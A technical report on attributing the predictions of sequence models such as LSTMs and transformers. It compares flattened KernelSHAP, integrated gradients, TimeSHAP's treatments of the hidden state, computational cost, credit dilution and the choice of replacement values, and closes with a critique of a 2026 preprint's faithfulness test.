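# Explaining sequence models: what is lost when the input window is flattened, and how to keep time in the explanation

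## What a sequence model computes and what a flattened explanation sees

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that computes a prediction from observations given in time order. Researchers have built such models to estimate a child's risk of death from hourly hospital records and to spot stolen bank accounts from a history of logins and payments. The doctor or fraud analyst who receives the prediction often asks which observations produced it.

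A prediction is usually explained with attributions, numbers that measure how much each input contributed to it. The best-known methods for computing attributions work on an unordered list of inputs. The simplest way to apply them to a sequence model is to flatten the sequence, treating every recorded value as a separate input with no order or relation to the others. Critics hold that flattened explanations take a lot of computation and hide the structure that the model uses. How far they are right depends on the model, the question, and differences between methods that the literature tends to overlook.

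### The window and the recurrence

The model's input is a window $X$ of $T$ time steps. The values of the $D$ variables at step $t$ form a vector $x_t$, and these vectors are the rows of a $T \times D$ matrix. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses the same notation. A cell is one entry of the matrix, the value of one variable at one step. A day of hourly readings from a weather station with 14 instruments has 24 × 14 = 336 cells.

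A recurrent model reads the window one step at a time. After each step it updates a hidden state, a summary of the past that it carries forward, and it computes the prediction from the last one:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad F(X) = f(h_T).$$

The update rule $g$ is the same at every step, and $F$ denotes the full computation from window to prediction. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for the simplest network of this kind as $h_t = \sigma(W^{in} x_t + W^{rec} h_{t-1} + b)$, where the $W$s are matrices of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU) add gates, which are learned factors that scale how much of the old summary is kept and how much of the new step enters it. An LSTM carries two vectors forward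 instead of one, and "hidden state" here refers to both.

Other sequence models have no running summary. A convolutional model slides a short filter along the window with the same weights at every position, so each pass combines only neighbouring steps. Stacking layers, or letting the filter skip steps, allows the model to combine more distant ones. A transformer compares all the steps with one another at once and takes weighted averages of them, with weights that depend on how well the steps match. This operation does not depend on the order of the steps, so designers add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each step's place. Flattening applies to all of these models, but only recurrent ones raise the question of what to do with a hidden state.

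A very small recurrent model will serve as a running example. It has one variable, starts from $h_0 = 0$, and follows the rule

$$h_t = a \cdot h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

with $a$ a fixed number between 0 and 1 and $h_T$ as the output. Each step multiplies the old summary by $a$ and adds the new observation. Substituting the rule into itself gives $h_2 = a x_1 + x_2$, then $h_3 = a^2 x_1 + a x_2 + x_3$, and in general

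$$h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{T-t} x_t.$$

This sum is the flattened form. For $a = 0.5$ and $T = 4$ it is $0.125\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 0.5\,x_3 + x_4$, a function of four separate inputs. It gives the same output as the recurrent form on every window, but it no longer shows that the four weights come from one number $a$, or that $x_1$ reached the output through $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$.

### Four ways to attribute a prediction

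Shapley-based methods need a rule for leaving an input out. A network built for 336 inputs cannot run on 300, so the analyst fills the missing cells with replacement values, such as each variable's average in the training data. The cells that keep their real values form a coalition $S$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output on the resulting window. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP family of methods, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the cells in $S$, then simplified the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that the exact and simplified versions agree only when the inputs are independent. Neighbouring time steps rarely are, so the two versions usually differ for time series.

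The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here a player is whatever unit receives one number. In a flattened window every cell is a player, so there are $M = T \times D$ of them. The value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. The bracket is the change in the output when player $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front has a plain meaning: start with every cell at its replacement value, restore the real values one at a time in a random order, and the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is thus the average change at the moment when $i$ returns. The values of all players add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the gap between the real prediction and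 the base value, which is the output with everything replaced.

These orders of restoring cells do not depend on time. For any two cells from different time steps, half of the orders restore the later one first. Shuffling the columns of the flattened list and adjusting the model to match would not change any cell's Shapley value.

Suppose a model multiplies the values in a two-step window, $F = x_1 x_2$, an example that Sarpong and Commey use for inputs in general. The real values are (1, 1) and the replacement values are (0, 0). Restoring $x_1$ first leaves the product at 0, and restoring $x_2$ then raises it to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input ½. With replacement values (1, 0), $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, although the model and its prediction are unchanged.

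KernelSHAP is a way to estimate Shapley values without going through the formula term by term. It describes each coalition by a string $z$ of ones (real) and zeros (replaced), and fits a linear model $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the outputs by weighted least squares:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl[v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

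Here $|z|$ is the number of ones. The weight is largest for coalitions that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. With four players it is ¼ for coalitions of one or three and ⅛ for coalitions of two. For the empty and the full coalition the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that these infinite weights amount to two constraints. The intercept $\phi_0$ must equal the base value, and the coefficients must add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value. In the product example both one-player coalitions give an output of 0 and the coefficients must sum to 1, so the least-squares solution is again ½ and ½. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit over all coalitions always returns the exact Shapley values. The idea is older than SHAP, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for such calculations, gives joint credit to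 a 1988 paper by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau. In practice users fit the regression to a sample of coalitions. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only the model's outputs.

The input gradient can be computed without removing any inputs. It is the derivative $\partial F / \partial x_{t,d}$, the rate at which the prediction changes with a small change in one cell. The simplest saliency map is a grid of its absolute values. The gradient measures sensitivity at one point, which can differ a good deal from a cell's contribution to the prediction. In the product example, both gradients are 1, so their sum is twice the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a clearer example with a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving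 $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline window $X'$ to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(X' + \alpha (X - X')\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha.$$

The integrated gradients attributions add up to $F(X) - F(X')$. On the product example with a zero baseline, they are ½ and ½, the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and real values (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns everything to $x_1$, the input that sets the minimum, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Integrated gradients is more practical in that 20 to 300 calls to the network are enough, but it requires access to gradients. On a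 linear model such as the running example, the choice hardly matters, because with the same fixed replacement values both methods give a cell its weight times its difference from the replacement value.

### Flat models, flat explanations and last-step explanations

Arguments about flattening often mix up cases in which different things are flat. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide two of these cases on a single task. They trained models to imitate integrated assessment models, which are large simulators that project energy use and emissions to 2100, usually in steps of five or ten years. The inputs include the carbon price, population and technology costs.

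One of their models, XGBoost, is itself flat. It is an ensemble of decision trees with no built-in way to represent sequence, so the team supplied the recent past as extra columns. Each row holds the current inputs and the output's values at the two preceding steps. An explanation that lists those columns as separate inputs therefore matches what the model receives. The model also predicts well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance it accounts for) of 0.975, against 0.971 for the team's LSTM. But the top-ranked input for CO₂ emissions is the previous value of CO₂ emissions. After the first steps of a scenario, that value is the model's own earlier prediction, which depended partly on earlier carbon prices and populations. Even for a flat model, then, a one-step explanation can hide the influence of those earlier inputs. Shin and colleagues warn readers not to mistake the lagged output for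 an outside driver.

The same study also gives a flat explanation of a recurrent model, an LSTM that reads the inputs of the current step and the two before it and carries a hidden state between steps. The team used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines from the data, and then summed the attributions over the three steps. The carbon price now ranks first for CO₂, since this model does not take lagged output as an input. The explanation method covered the whole window, but the team reported only the sums, which don't show whether the current carbon price mattered or the one from ten years earlier. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treats every cell of a 24-step window as a player for an LSTM, a transformer and a linear forecaster, and keeps the time axis in the output.

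Another approach explains a recurrent model only at its last step. Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, worked with an LSTM at Children's Hospital Los Angeles that updates a child's estimated risk of death every hour from 398 variables. The inputs are changes since the previous hour, so a zero means "no change". KernelSHAP divides each hour's prediction among that hour's inputs alone, with zero as the replacement value. In the paper's example, the predicted risk is 0.45 and the background is 0.15. The difference of 0.30 splits into 0.25 for a drop in heart rate, −0.15 for a rise in blood pressure and 0.20 for a steady dose of epinephrine. The background is the risk the model would have given without any new measurements that hour, so it includes the effect of everything that had happened to the child up to then.

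This procedure's output explains a different prediction for each hour. The attributions for hour 10 explain the risk estimate at hour 10 and do not show how hour 10 affected the estimate at hour 60. The output is easy to misread because the hourly attributions, placed side by side, form a grid with one entry per variable and hour, the same shape as a saliency map for the whole stay.

This may do little harm for some purposes. Ho and colleagues also developed a second method, which searches all hours together for a small set of inputs whose removal brings every prediction close to zero. When they averaged each method's results over 2,008 hospital stays and ranked the variables, 39 of the top 50 were common to both. This agreement is only loose support, because the two methods differ in more than their treatment of time. It also concerns only which variables matter in general, since averaging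 removed any evidence about when they matter.

### Three treatments of the hidden state

The hospital study is one example of a more general choice. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021), which adapted KernelSHAP to sequences, lists three things an analyst can do with the hidden state when altering a recurrent model's input.

| Treatment | Players | Where the past ends up |
|---|---|---|
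| Freeze $h_{T-1}$ | the $D$ variables of the last step | in the base value |
| Treat $h_{T-1}$ as one extra input | the same $D$ variables, plus the hidden state | in a single number |
| Perturb the whole sequence | variables, steps or cells of the entire window | divided among the players |

Freezing means computing $h_{T-1}$ once from the real history and then altering only $x_T$. This shows what the newest observation added, given everything so far, which is roughly what a nurse wants to know when asking why the alarm went off this hour and not last hour. But freezing cannot credit any earlier event. In the running example, $h_T = a \cdot h_{T-1} + x_T$, and freezing leaves the whole first term unexplained.

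The second treatment makes the hidden state a player alongside the current variables, so it keeps its real value in some coalitions and is replaced in others. The analyst learns how much of the prediction rests on the past as a whole, which is useful for checking whether a model ignores its history or depends on little else. But this single number does not show how much each past event contributed. The analyst also has to choose a replacement for the hidden state, a difficulty the list omits. Unlike a heart rate, the hidden state's components have no natural "normal" value. One option is to run the model on a history made up of replacement values and use the resulting hidden state.

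In the third treatment, the analyst alters inputs anywhere in the window and reruns the model from the start, so every later hidden state changes too. This requires no access to the model's internals. Bento and colleagues used this approach for a GRU that detects account takeovers. Across sequences that the model flagged, the event under scrutiny accounted on average for 41% of the score and the earlier events for 59%. In one sequence of 286 events, which the model scored at 0.84, the current transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account's settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and further transactions followed that change, a pattern that fraud analysts know from stolen accounts. If the hidden state had been frozen, the earlier events' contributions would have been absorbed into the base value.

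According to the same paper, other methods would have given 100% of the credit to the most recent event. This criticism is fair for last-step explanations, and the paper describes KernelSHAP as if it could only be used that way. But KernelSHAP accepts any list of players, including all the cells of a window. Perturbing the whole sequence with each cell as its own player produces the flattened explanation. This explanation includes every past event and is computed by running the altered inputs through the full recurrence, so the problem with flattening is not that it neglects the past.

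Two complaints do apply to it. The first is that it loses dependencies. Kim and Park argue that flattening the input into independent cells can distort the structure that variables form together over time, and that KernelSHAP treats the cells as a static set, ignoring continuity between steps and variables that move together. The second is the amount of computation. An exact calculation requires the model's output for all $2^{T \times D}$ coalitions. *TempShap*, by Zhao and colleagues, puts the count at $2^{336}$ for the 336 cells of the weather window.

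## Working out what one input per time step costs

A flattened window of $T$ time steps with $D$ variables has $2^{TD}$ coalitions, so each extra step adds $D$ players and multiplies the number of coalitions by $2^D$. With ten variables, one step has 1,024 coalitions, two steps have about a million and three have about a billion, so an exact calculation becomes impractical within the first few steps. A window of 50 steps has 500 players and about $3 \times 10^{150}$ coalitions.

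### What sampling changes

In practice, analysts run KernelSHAP on a sample of $K$ coalitions, so the amount of computation depends on how fast $K$ must grow with the number of players, $M = TD$. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) proves that a modified KernelSHAP needs only on the order of $M \log M$ coalitions to bring the regression's squared error close to its minimum. *Adalina* (2026) gives a bound for another modified version that is proportional to $M$ once the analyst has fixed the tolerated error and the chance of exceeding it. These results contradict a claim in *WindowSHAP*, a paper by Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues on explaining models of hospital data, that $K$ must grow exponentially to keep the estimates accurate.

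$K$ cannot be much smaller than that. The regression has $M$ coefficients with a fixed sum, which leaves $M - 1$ to determine. *Shapley Values* (2025) states this as a rank condition on the sampled coalitions, which requires at least 499 different coalitions for 500 cells.

Suppose, then, that the analyst draws $c$ coalitions per player. A recurrent model runs through all $T$ steps for each one, so the total number of hidden-state updates is

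$$c \cdot TD \cdot T = c\,D\,T^2.$$

A window ten times as long takes a hundred times as much computation. A transformer compares all the steps with one another, so the computation for a single call already grows as $T^2$ and the total as $T^3$.

The regression also takes computation, on the order of $K M^2$ operations according to Musco and Witter. With $K$ proportional to $M$, this grows as $T^3$ and eventually exceeds the computation for calls to a recurrent model, though usually only for long windows. An LSTM with 100 hidden units and ten variables needs about 4 × 100 × 110 = 44,000 multiplications per step. Setting $K \cdot T \cdot 44{,}000$ equal to $K \cdot (10T)^2$ shows that the regression overtakes the model calls at 440 steps. If the analyst averages each coalition's output over 100 background windows, this happens at 44,000 steps. These figures fit Musco and Witter's remark that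 model calls typically take most of the computation.

SHAP, the Python library that implements Lundberg and Lee's methods, uses $K = 2M + 2048$ by default. With ten variables, the default works out as follows.

| Steps | Players | Coalitions | Default $K$ | $K$ per player | Hidden-state updates per background window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,068, enough for all | – | about 1,000 |
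| 50 | 500 | $3 \times 10^{150}$ | 3,048 | 6.1 | 152,400 |
| 500 | 5,000 | $10^{1505}$ | 12,048 | 2.4 | 6.0 million |

When the window grows from 50 to 500 steps, the computation grows 40-fold instead of 100-fold, but only because the library samples fewer coalitions per player. The estimates for the longer window are therefore likely to be less accurate.

SHAP's default of selecting ten inputs before it fits the final regression matters more to anyone reading the output. This default has applied since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. An analyst who passes in 500 cells and keeps the default gets at least 490 zeros, which are easy to mistake for evidence that the model ignores those cells. The KernelSHAP in Captum, a library for PyTorch models, draws 25 samples by default, far too few to determine 500 coefficients. Captum's documentation recommends grouping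 the inputs.

Measured running times are much shorter than the coalition counts suggest. Nayebi and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to a model with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, or 7,440 cells. An exact calculation would need about $10^{2239}$ coalitions, but sampling took 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory. Merging every ten steps into one player cut the processor time by 80%. This almost exactly matches SHAP's default formula, which lowers the number of sampled coalitions, $K$, by 79%, from 16,928 to 3,536. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim call one player per step computationally prohibitive for series longer than about 100 steps. That is true of exact calculation, but the limit is far too strict for sampling. Still, at 104 seconds per prediction, a thousand patients would take 29 hours, and many machines do not have 90 GB of memory.

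### Weights too small to store

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, report a different obstacle. They write that KernelSHAP becomes impossible for long windows because its regression weights underflow, meaning that they become too small for the computer to store and turn into zero. The cause is the binomial coefficient in the kernel's denominator, which counts the coalitions of a given size. The weight is smallest for coalitions that keep half the players, where Stirling's approximation gives

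$$\pi_{\min} \approx \frac{5}{\sqrt{M}}\,2^{-M}.$$

Villani and colleagues do not give the length at which this happens, but it follows from the standard number formats. The smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$ in single precision (32 bits) and about $4.9 \times 10^{-324}$ in double precision (64 bits). Numbers start to lose digits somewhat above those limits.

| Format | Smallest weight loses digits from | Smallest weight becomes zero from | Steps at zero, with ten variables |
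|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 125 players | 149 players | 15 |
| Double precision | 1,020 players | 1,073 players | 108 |

Code that computes the whole denominator first fails with slightly fewer players, at 120 in single precision and 1,012 in double, because the denominator exceeds the largest number the format can hold. For the 500-cell window, the smallest weight is about $7 \times 10^{-152}$, which becomes zero in single precision but causes no problem in double. Villani and colleagues used windows of ten steps in their experiments. In double precision, those windows would underflow only with more than a hundred variables, so Villani and colleagues inferred the failure from the formula rather than measuring it.

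The weights are tiny because there are so many coalitions of middling size. Multiplying the weight of one coalition by the number of coalitions of size $s$ cancels the binomial coefficient:

$$\pi(s)\binom{M}{s} = \frac{M-1}{s(M-s)}.$$

For 500 players this ranges from 1 at $s = 1$ to 0.008 at $s = 250$, values that any format can store. A program can therefore draw a size with these probabilities, pick that many players at random, and weight each coalition in the regression by how often it was drawn. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, describe this two-step procedure as the standard one. Captum's source code follows it and gives every sampled coalition except the full and empty ones a weight of 1. The R package kernelshap also samples coalitions by kernel weight and then uses constant weights, according to a comment in its source file *utils kernelshap*.

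SHAP also uses a variant that avoids the underflow. When $K$ is large enough, it includes all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes and samples the rest by size. By Olsen and Jullum's rule, the default $K$ covers every coalition with just one real cell or just one replaced cell only up to about 210 cells. Above that, the library draws all the coalitions it uses at random. The underflow can therefore affect home-made code that evaluates the kernel coalition by coalition, but it is no reason to avoid the main libraries on long windows.

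### Many small shares

A flattened explanation can be hard to read even when the computation succeeds. Nayebi and colleagues point out that when neighbouring cells depend strongly on one another, their joint contribution spreads across them as many small Shapley values. This effect is called dilution in this report.

Suppose a model outputs the highest of 50 readings of one variable, where all the real readings are 1 and all the replacement values are 0. Any single real reading raises the output to 1, and since the readings are interchangeable, each gets a Shapley value of 1/50 = 0.02. If the hospital had recorded the variable only once, that reading would have received the full 1. The size of an attribution therefore depends on how often the hospital measured the variable. Switching from hourly to minute-by-minute records would make each attribution sixty times smaller, with no change in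 the patient or the prediction.

Small shares are also hard to estimate. An analyst could approximate the Shapley values by restoring the readings in random orders and averaging each reading's credit. In each order, the first reading restored gets a credit of 1 and the other 49 get 0. After $R$ orders, the typical error relative to the true share is $\sqrt{49/R}$. With 100 orders, that is an error of 0.014 on a true share of 0.02, and reducing the error to a tenth of the share takes 4,900 orders. The 50 credits add up to exactly 1 in every order, so the noise affects only how the total is divided among neighbouring readings. The sum over an episode's cells is therefore far steadier than the estimate for any single cell.

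KernelSHAP uses its model calls more efficiently than random orders do, but the theory gives little assurance that small shares are accurate. Musco and Witter's guarantee limits the error summed over all players, which can be low even when each small share is badly off. They add that guaranteeing the error relative to each Shapley value is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. SHAP's ten-input default makes this worse, because it has to choose ten of fifty equally important readings.

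Dilution doesn't always add sampling noise. In the running example $h_t = a \cdot h_{t-1} + x_t$, every cell adds a fixed amount regardless of the other cells' values, so KernelSHAP recovers the exact values from any sample that meets the rank condition. Sampling noise comes from interactions between cells, such as the redundancy among the 50 readings.

A diffuse explanation is not necessarily wrong. If a model averages 50 readings, a correct explanation gives each one a weight of one fiftieth. Nayebi and colleagues show a patient for whom KernelSHAP spread large attributions over nearly the whole record, while their own method concentrated on the final hours. They call the second pattern "more realistic and logical", but this is a judgement about what a model ought to use. Their numerical tests altered the cells with the highest attributions and measured how much worse the model became.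 KernelSHAP often did worse than their method on these tests, and did slightly better in one of six comparisons.

### Gradients and reused hidden states

Gradient methods avoid the explosion in coalitions because they don't test combinations of inputs. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradient for all $T \times D$ cells at once, and the work grows in proportion to $T$. Integrated gradients with 300 points on its path needs 300 such pairs of passes, whether the window has 50 cells or 5,000. Villani and colleagues also describe gradient methods as generally needing less computation than SHAP. Without coalition sampling there is no sampling noise, but the dilution remains. For a model that averages 50 readings, each gradient is 1/50.

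Perturbation can also need few model calls if the analyst doesn't test combinations of inputs. Feature ablation replaces one input at a time and records the change in the output, which takes 501 model calls for 500 cells. This goes wrong when inputs are redundant. In the example of the highest reading, replacing any one of the 50 leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives all of them zero. Ablation can do well when redundancy is mild. Le Nguyen and Ifrim compared methods on 30 artificial series, using a hand-written model for which they could specify the correct attributions. Ablation of ten segments took 0.39 seconds and reached a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct answer, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sampled Shapley values for ten segments took 7.86 seconds and reached 0.80. For certain models, an analyst can compute exact Shapley values without enumerating the coalitions.

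Reusing hidden states also reduces the computation for a recurrent model. If the first altered cell is at step $k$, every hidden state up to $h_{k-1}$ is the same as in the original run. A program that has stored those states can start from $h_{k-1}$ and compute only the remaining $T - k + 1$ updates. In the 286-event account-takeover sequence that Bento and colleagues studied, replacing only the settings change four events before the end would take 5 updates instead of 286. Replacing each step of a 50-step window in turn takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 updates instead of 2,500.

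KernelSHAP benefits much less, because most of its coalitions replace something near the start of the window. When a program draws the coalitions by size as described above, the chance that the first $b$ cells all keep their real values is

$$\frac{H_{M-1} - H_{b-1}}{2H_{M-1}}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k, \quad H_0 = 0.$$

For 50 steps of ten variables, summing this over $b = 10, 20, \dots, 490$ gives an average of 3.5 steps that the program can skip, or 7% of the work. Also storing the hidden states of the fully replaced window doubles the saving to 14%, because some coalitions begin with a run of replaced steps. The saving also requires access to the hidden state.

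## Choosing what stands in for a removed observation

As the product example showed, attributions depend on the replacement values. In a time series, the same cell can be credited with 0% or 40% of the prediction, depending on whether the replacement values are conditioned on the remaining cells.

### Off-distribution windows

Most series are autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring values resemble one another. A patient whose heart rate is 80 at noon rarely has a rate of 150 a minute later. If the analyst replaces the noon reading with another patient's and leaves the neighbouring readings unchanged, the window may contain a jump that no real patient would show. Such a window is an off-distribution input. The training data included no windows like it, so training did not constrain the model's output on it.

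A two-step series illustrates how often this happens. Let $X_2 = 0.8\,X_1 + \text{noise}$, where both values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.6. Suppose the real window is (1, 1). Given the first value, about 95% of real second values lie within 1.2 of 0.8. Independent replacement ignores the first value and draws the second from the whole data set, so 37% of its draws fall outside that range. In a longer series that follows the same rule, a cell with neighbours on both sides has a narrower spread of plausible values, with a standard deviation of 0.47 instead of 0.6.

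The analyst can keep the replacement values for a coalition consistent with one another by taking them all from one real background window. Jumps then occur only where a real cell borders a replaced one, but a random coalition that keeps 25 of 50 steps still has 25 such borders on average. A fixed replacement value, which Sarpong and Commey treat as a limiting case of independent replacement, avoids extreme draws, but a series that drops to its average and back a dozen times is hardly realistic either.

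### One model, two explanations

Suppose the model is $f = x_2$, so it ignores the first step. Both observed values are 1 and both means are 0. Conditional replacement draws the missing value from its distribution given the value that stays, so keeping $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.8.

| Cells at their real values | Output with independent replacement | Output with conditional replacement |
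|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, restoring $x_1$ never changes the output, so the Shapley values are (0, 1). With conditional replacement, restoring $x_1$ first adds 0.8 and restoring it second adds nothing. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for $x_2$.

The 0.4 is mediated, or indirect, influence, because $x_1$ matters only by predicting a later input that the model uses. Influence is direct when the model uses the input itself. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) derives the general form of this example and separates the two kinds of influence. When an input returns, the method first inserts its real value while the missing inputs keep their old distribution. The resulting change is the direct part. The method then adjusts that distribution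 to the new value, and the further change is the indirect part. For $x_1$ the direct part is zero in both orders. Independent replacement never makes this adjustment, so it can measure only direct influence.

Conditional replacement follows correlations, which need not be causal. If an unrecorded illness drives both readings, altering the first would leave the second unchanged, yet $x_1$ still gets 0.4. Heskes and colleagues' own version is based on what would happen if someone set $x_1$ to its value, and gives $x_1$ zero in this case. To use it, the analyst has to know or assume which variables cause which.

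### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for independent replacement. They distinguished a quantity in the world from the number fed into the algorithm. Heart rates at noon and at one o'clock are correlated, but an analyst can change the algorithm's first input without changing the second. The analyst should therefore average over the ordinary distribution of the other inputs, regardless of the first input's value. In their example, two binary inputs are always equal and the model returns the first. When both are 1, conditional replacement gives the second input an attribution of 0.25, although the model ignores it. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the independence shortcut in SHAP was conceptually right and that the conditional definition it was meant to approximate was wrong.

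Heskes and colleagues objected that independent replacement misses what people usually want to know. Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Independent replacement gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C, leaving out that this temperature is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the use, and tested both rules on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the independent attribution $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much the output falls when input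 $i$ is set to its mean. The test is still relevant to a rejected applicant, who wants to know what would change the bank's score.

Their other task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. Conditional replacement recovered more of them than independent replacement did from a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Independent replacement improved similarly when they trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Some of the apparent fault in the replacement rule may therefore come from the model.

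The same split appears in sequence models. Independent replacement suits an engineer who wants to know whether a broken sensor feed could change the forecast, because that question is about the model's formula. A doctor who wants to know when a patient's record first indicated danger also cares about early readings that matter through later ones, so an attribution of zero to $x_1$ would be misleading.

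Recent work has not settled on a standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, default to the independent version. Conditional values are harder to compute because the analyst must estimate a distribution of the missing cells for every coalition. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the estimates converged more slowly as correlation rose.

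### A test on three small models

In July 2026 a preprint, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), argued that most existing methods confuse direct with mediated influence. Its standard of correctness is a graph with an arrow from an input cell to the forecast whenever the cell still carries information about the forecast once one knows all the other inputs. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph) if it implies the same dependencies. The preprint reduces this to two conditions:

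- **On-manifold evaluation.** Attributions depend only on how the model behaves on windows that the data can produce. Two models that agree on all such windows must get the same attributions.
- **Conditional separation.** A cell gets zero if it is independent of the forecast given all the other cells.

The test uses windows of two steps and three models:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma\,(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

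For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the data follow $X_2 = \delta X_1 + \text{noise}$. $f_1$ uses $x_1$ only through $x_2$, while $f_2$ also uses it directly. For $f_3$, the relation $X_2 = \delta X_1$ is exact, so on every real window the bracket is zero and $f_3$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$. A correct method should therefore score $x_1$ at zero for $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero for $f_2$.

Among the eleven methods are ShapTime and TS-MULE, two perturbation methods for time series, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. FIT and Dynamask are explained below, and WinIT extends FIT to delayed effects. The preprint reports these scores for $x_1$:

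| Method | $f_1$ (correct: 0) | $f_2$ (correct: above 0) | $f_3$ (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
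| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These numbers weaken the preprint's main argument. Its Theorem 1 states that SHAP is not DAG-faithful in general, and the proof uses a model like $f_1$. According to the proof, both the independent and the conditional version of SHAP give $x_1$ a nonzero value, because knowing $x_1$ changes the expected forecast. This is true of the conditional version, as the 0.4 in the earlier example shows, but with independent replacement, knowing $x_1$ does not change the expected forecast, so KernelSHAP gives it a value of 0.00.

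KernelSHAP's other scores also match independent replacement. The saliency scores imply $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma\delta = 0.25$, so $\delta = 0.5$. If $X_1$ is a standard normal variable, its average distance from the mean is 0.80, and independent replacement should score 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 on $f_2$ and 0.20 on $f_3$, close to KernelSHAP's 0.42 and 0.20. Theorem 1 states only that SHAP fails on some model, so $f_3$ could still support the theorem for SHAP with independent replacement, but the proof as written does not.

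The appendix has the same problem. It analyses the quantity

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\bigr|,$$

which is positive for $f_1$ and takes the same value for $f_1$ and $f_2$ when $\gamma = -2\beta\delta$. The appendix then extends this failure to SHAP and TimeSHAP, on the ground that their scores are at least a positive multiple of $\Phi$. The zeros in the table contradict this. Terminology may have contributed to the mistake. In the Shapley literature, "marginal" refers to replacement that ignores the values kept, while $\Phi$ conditions on the value kept.

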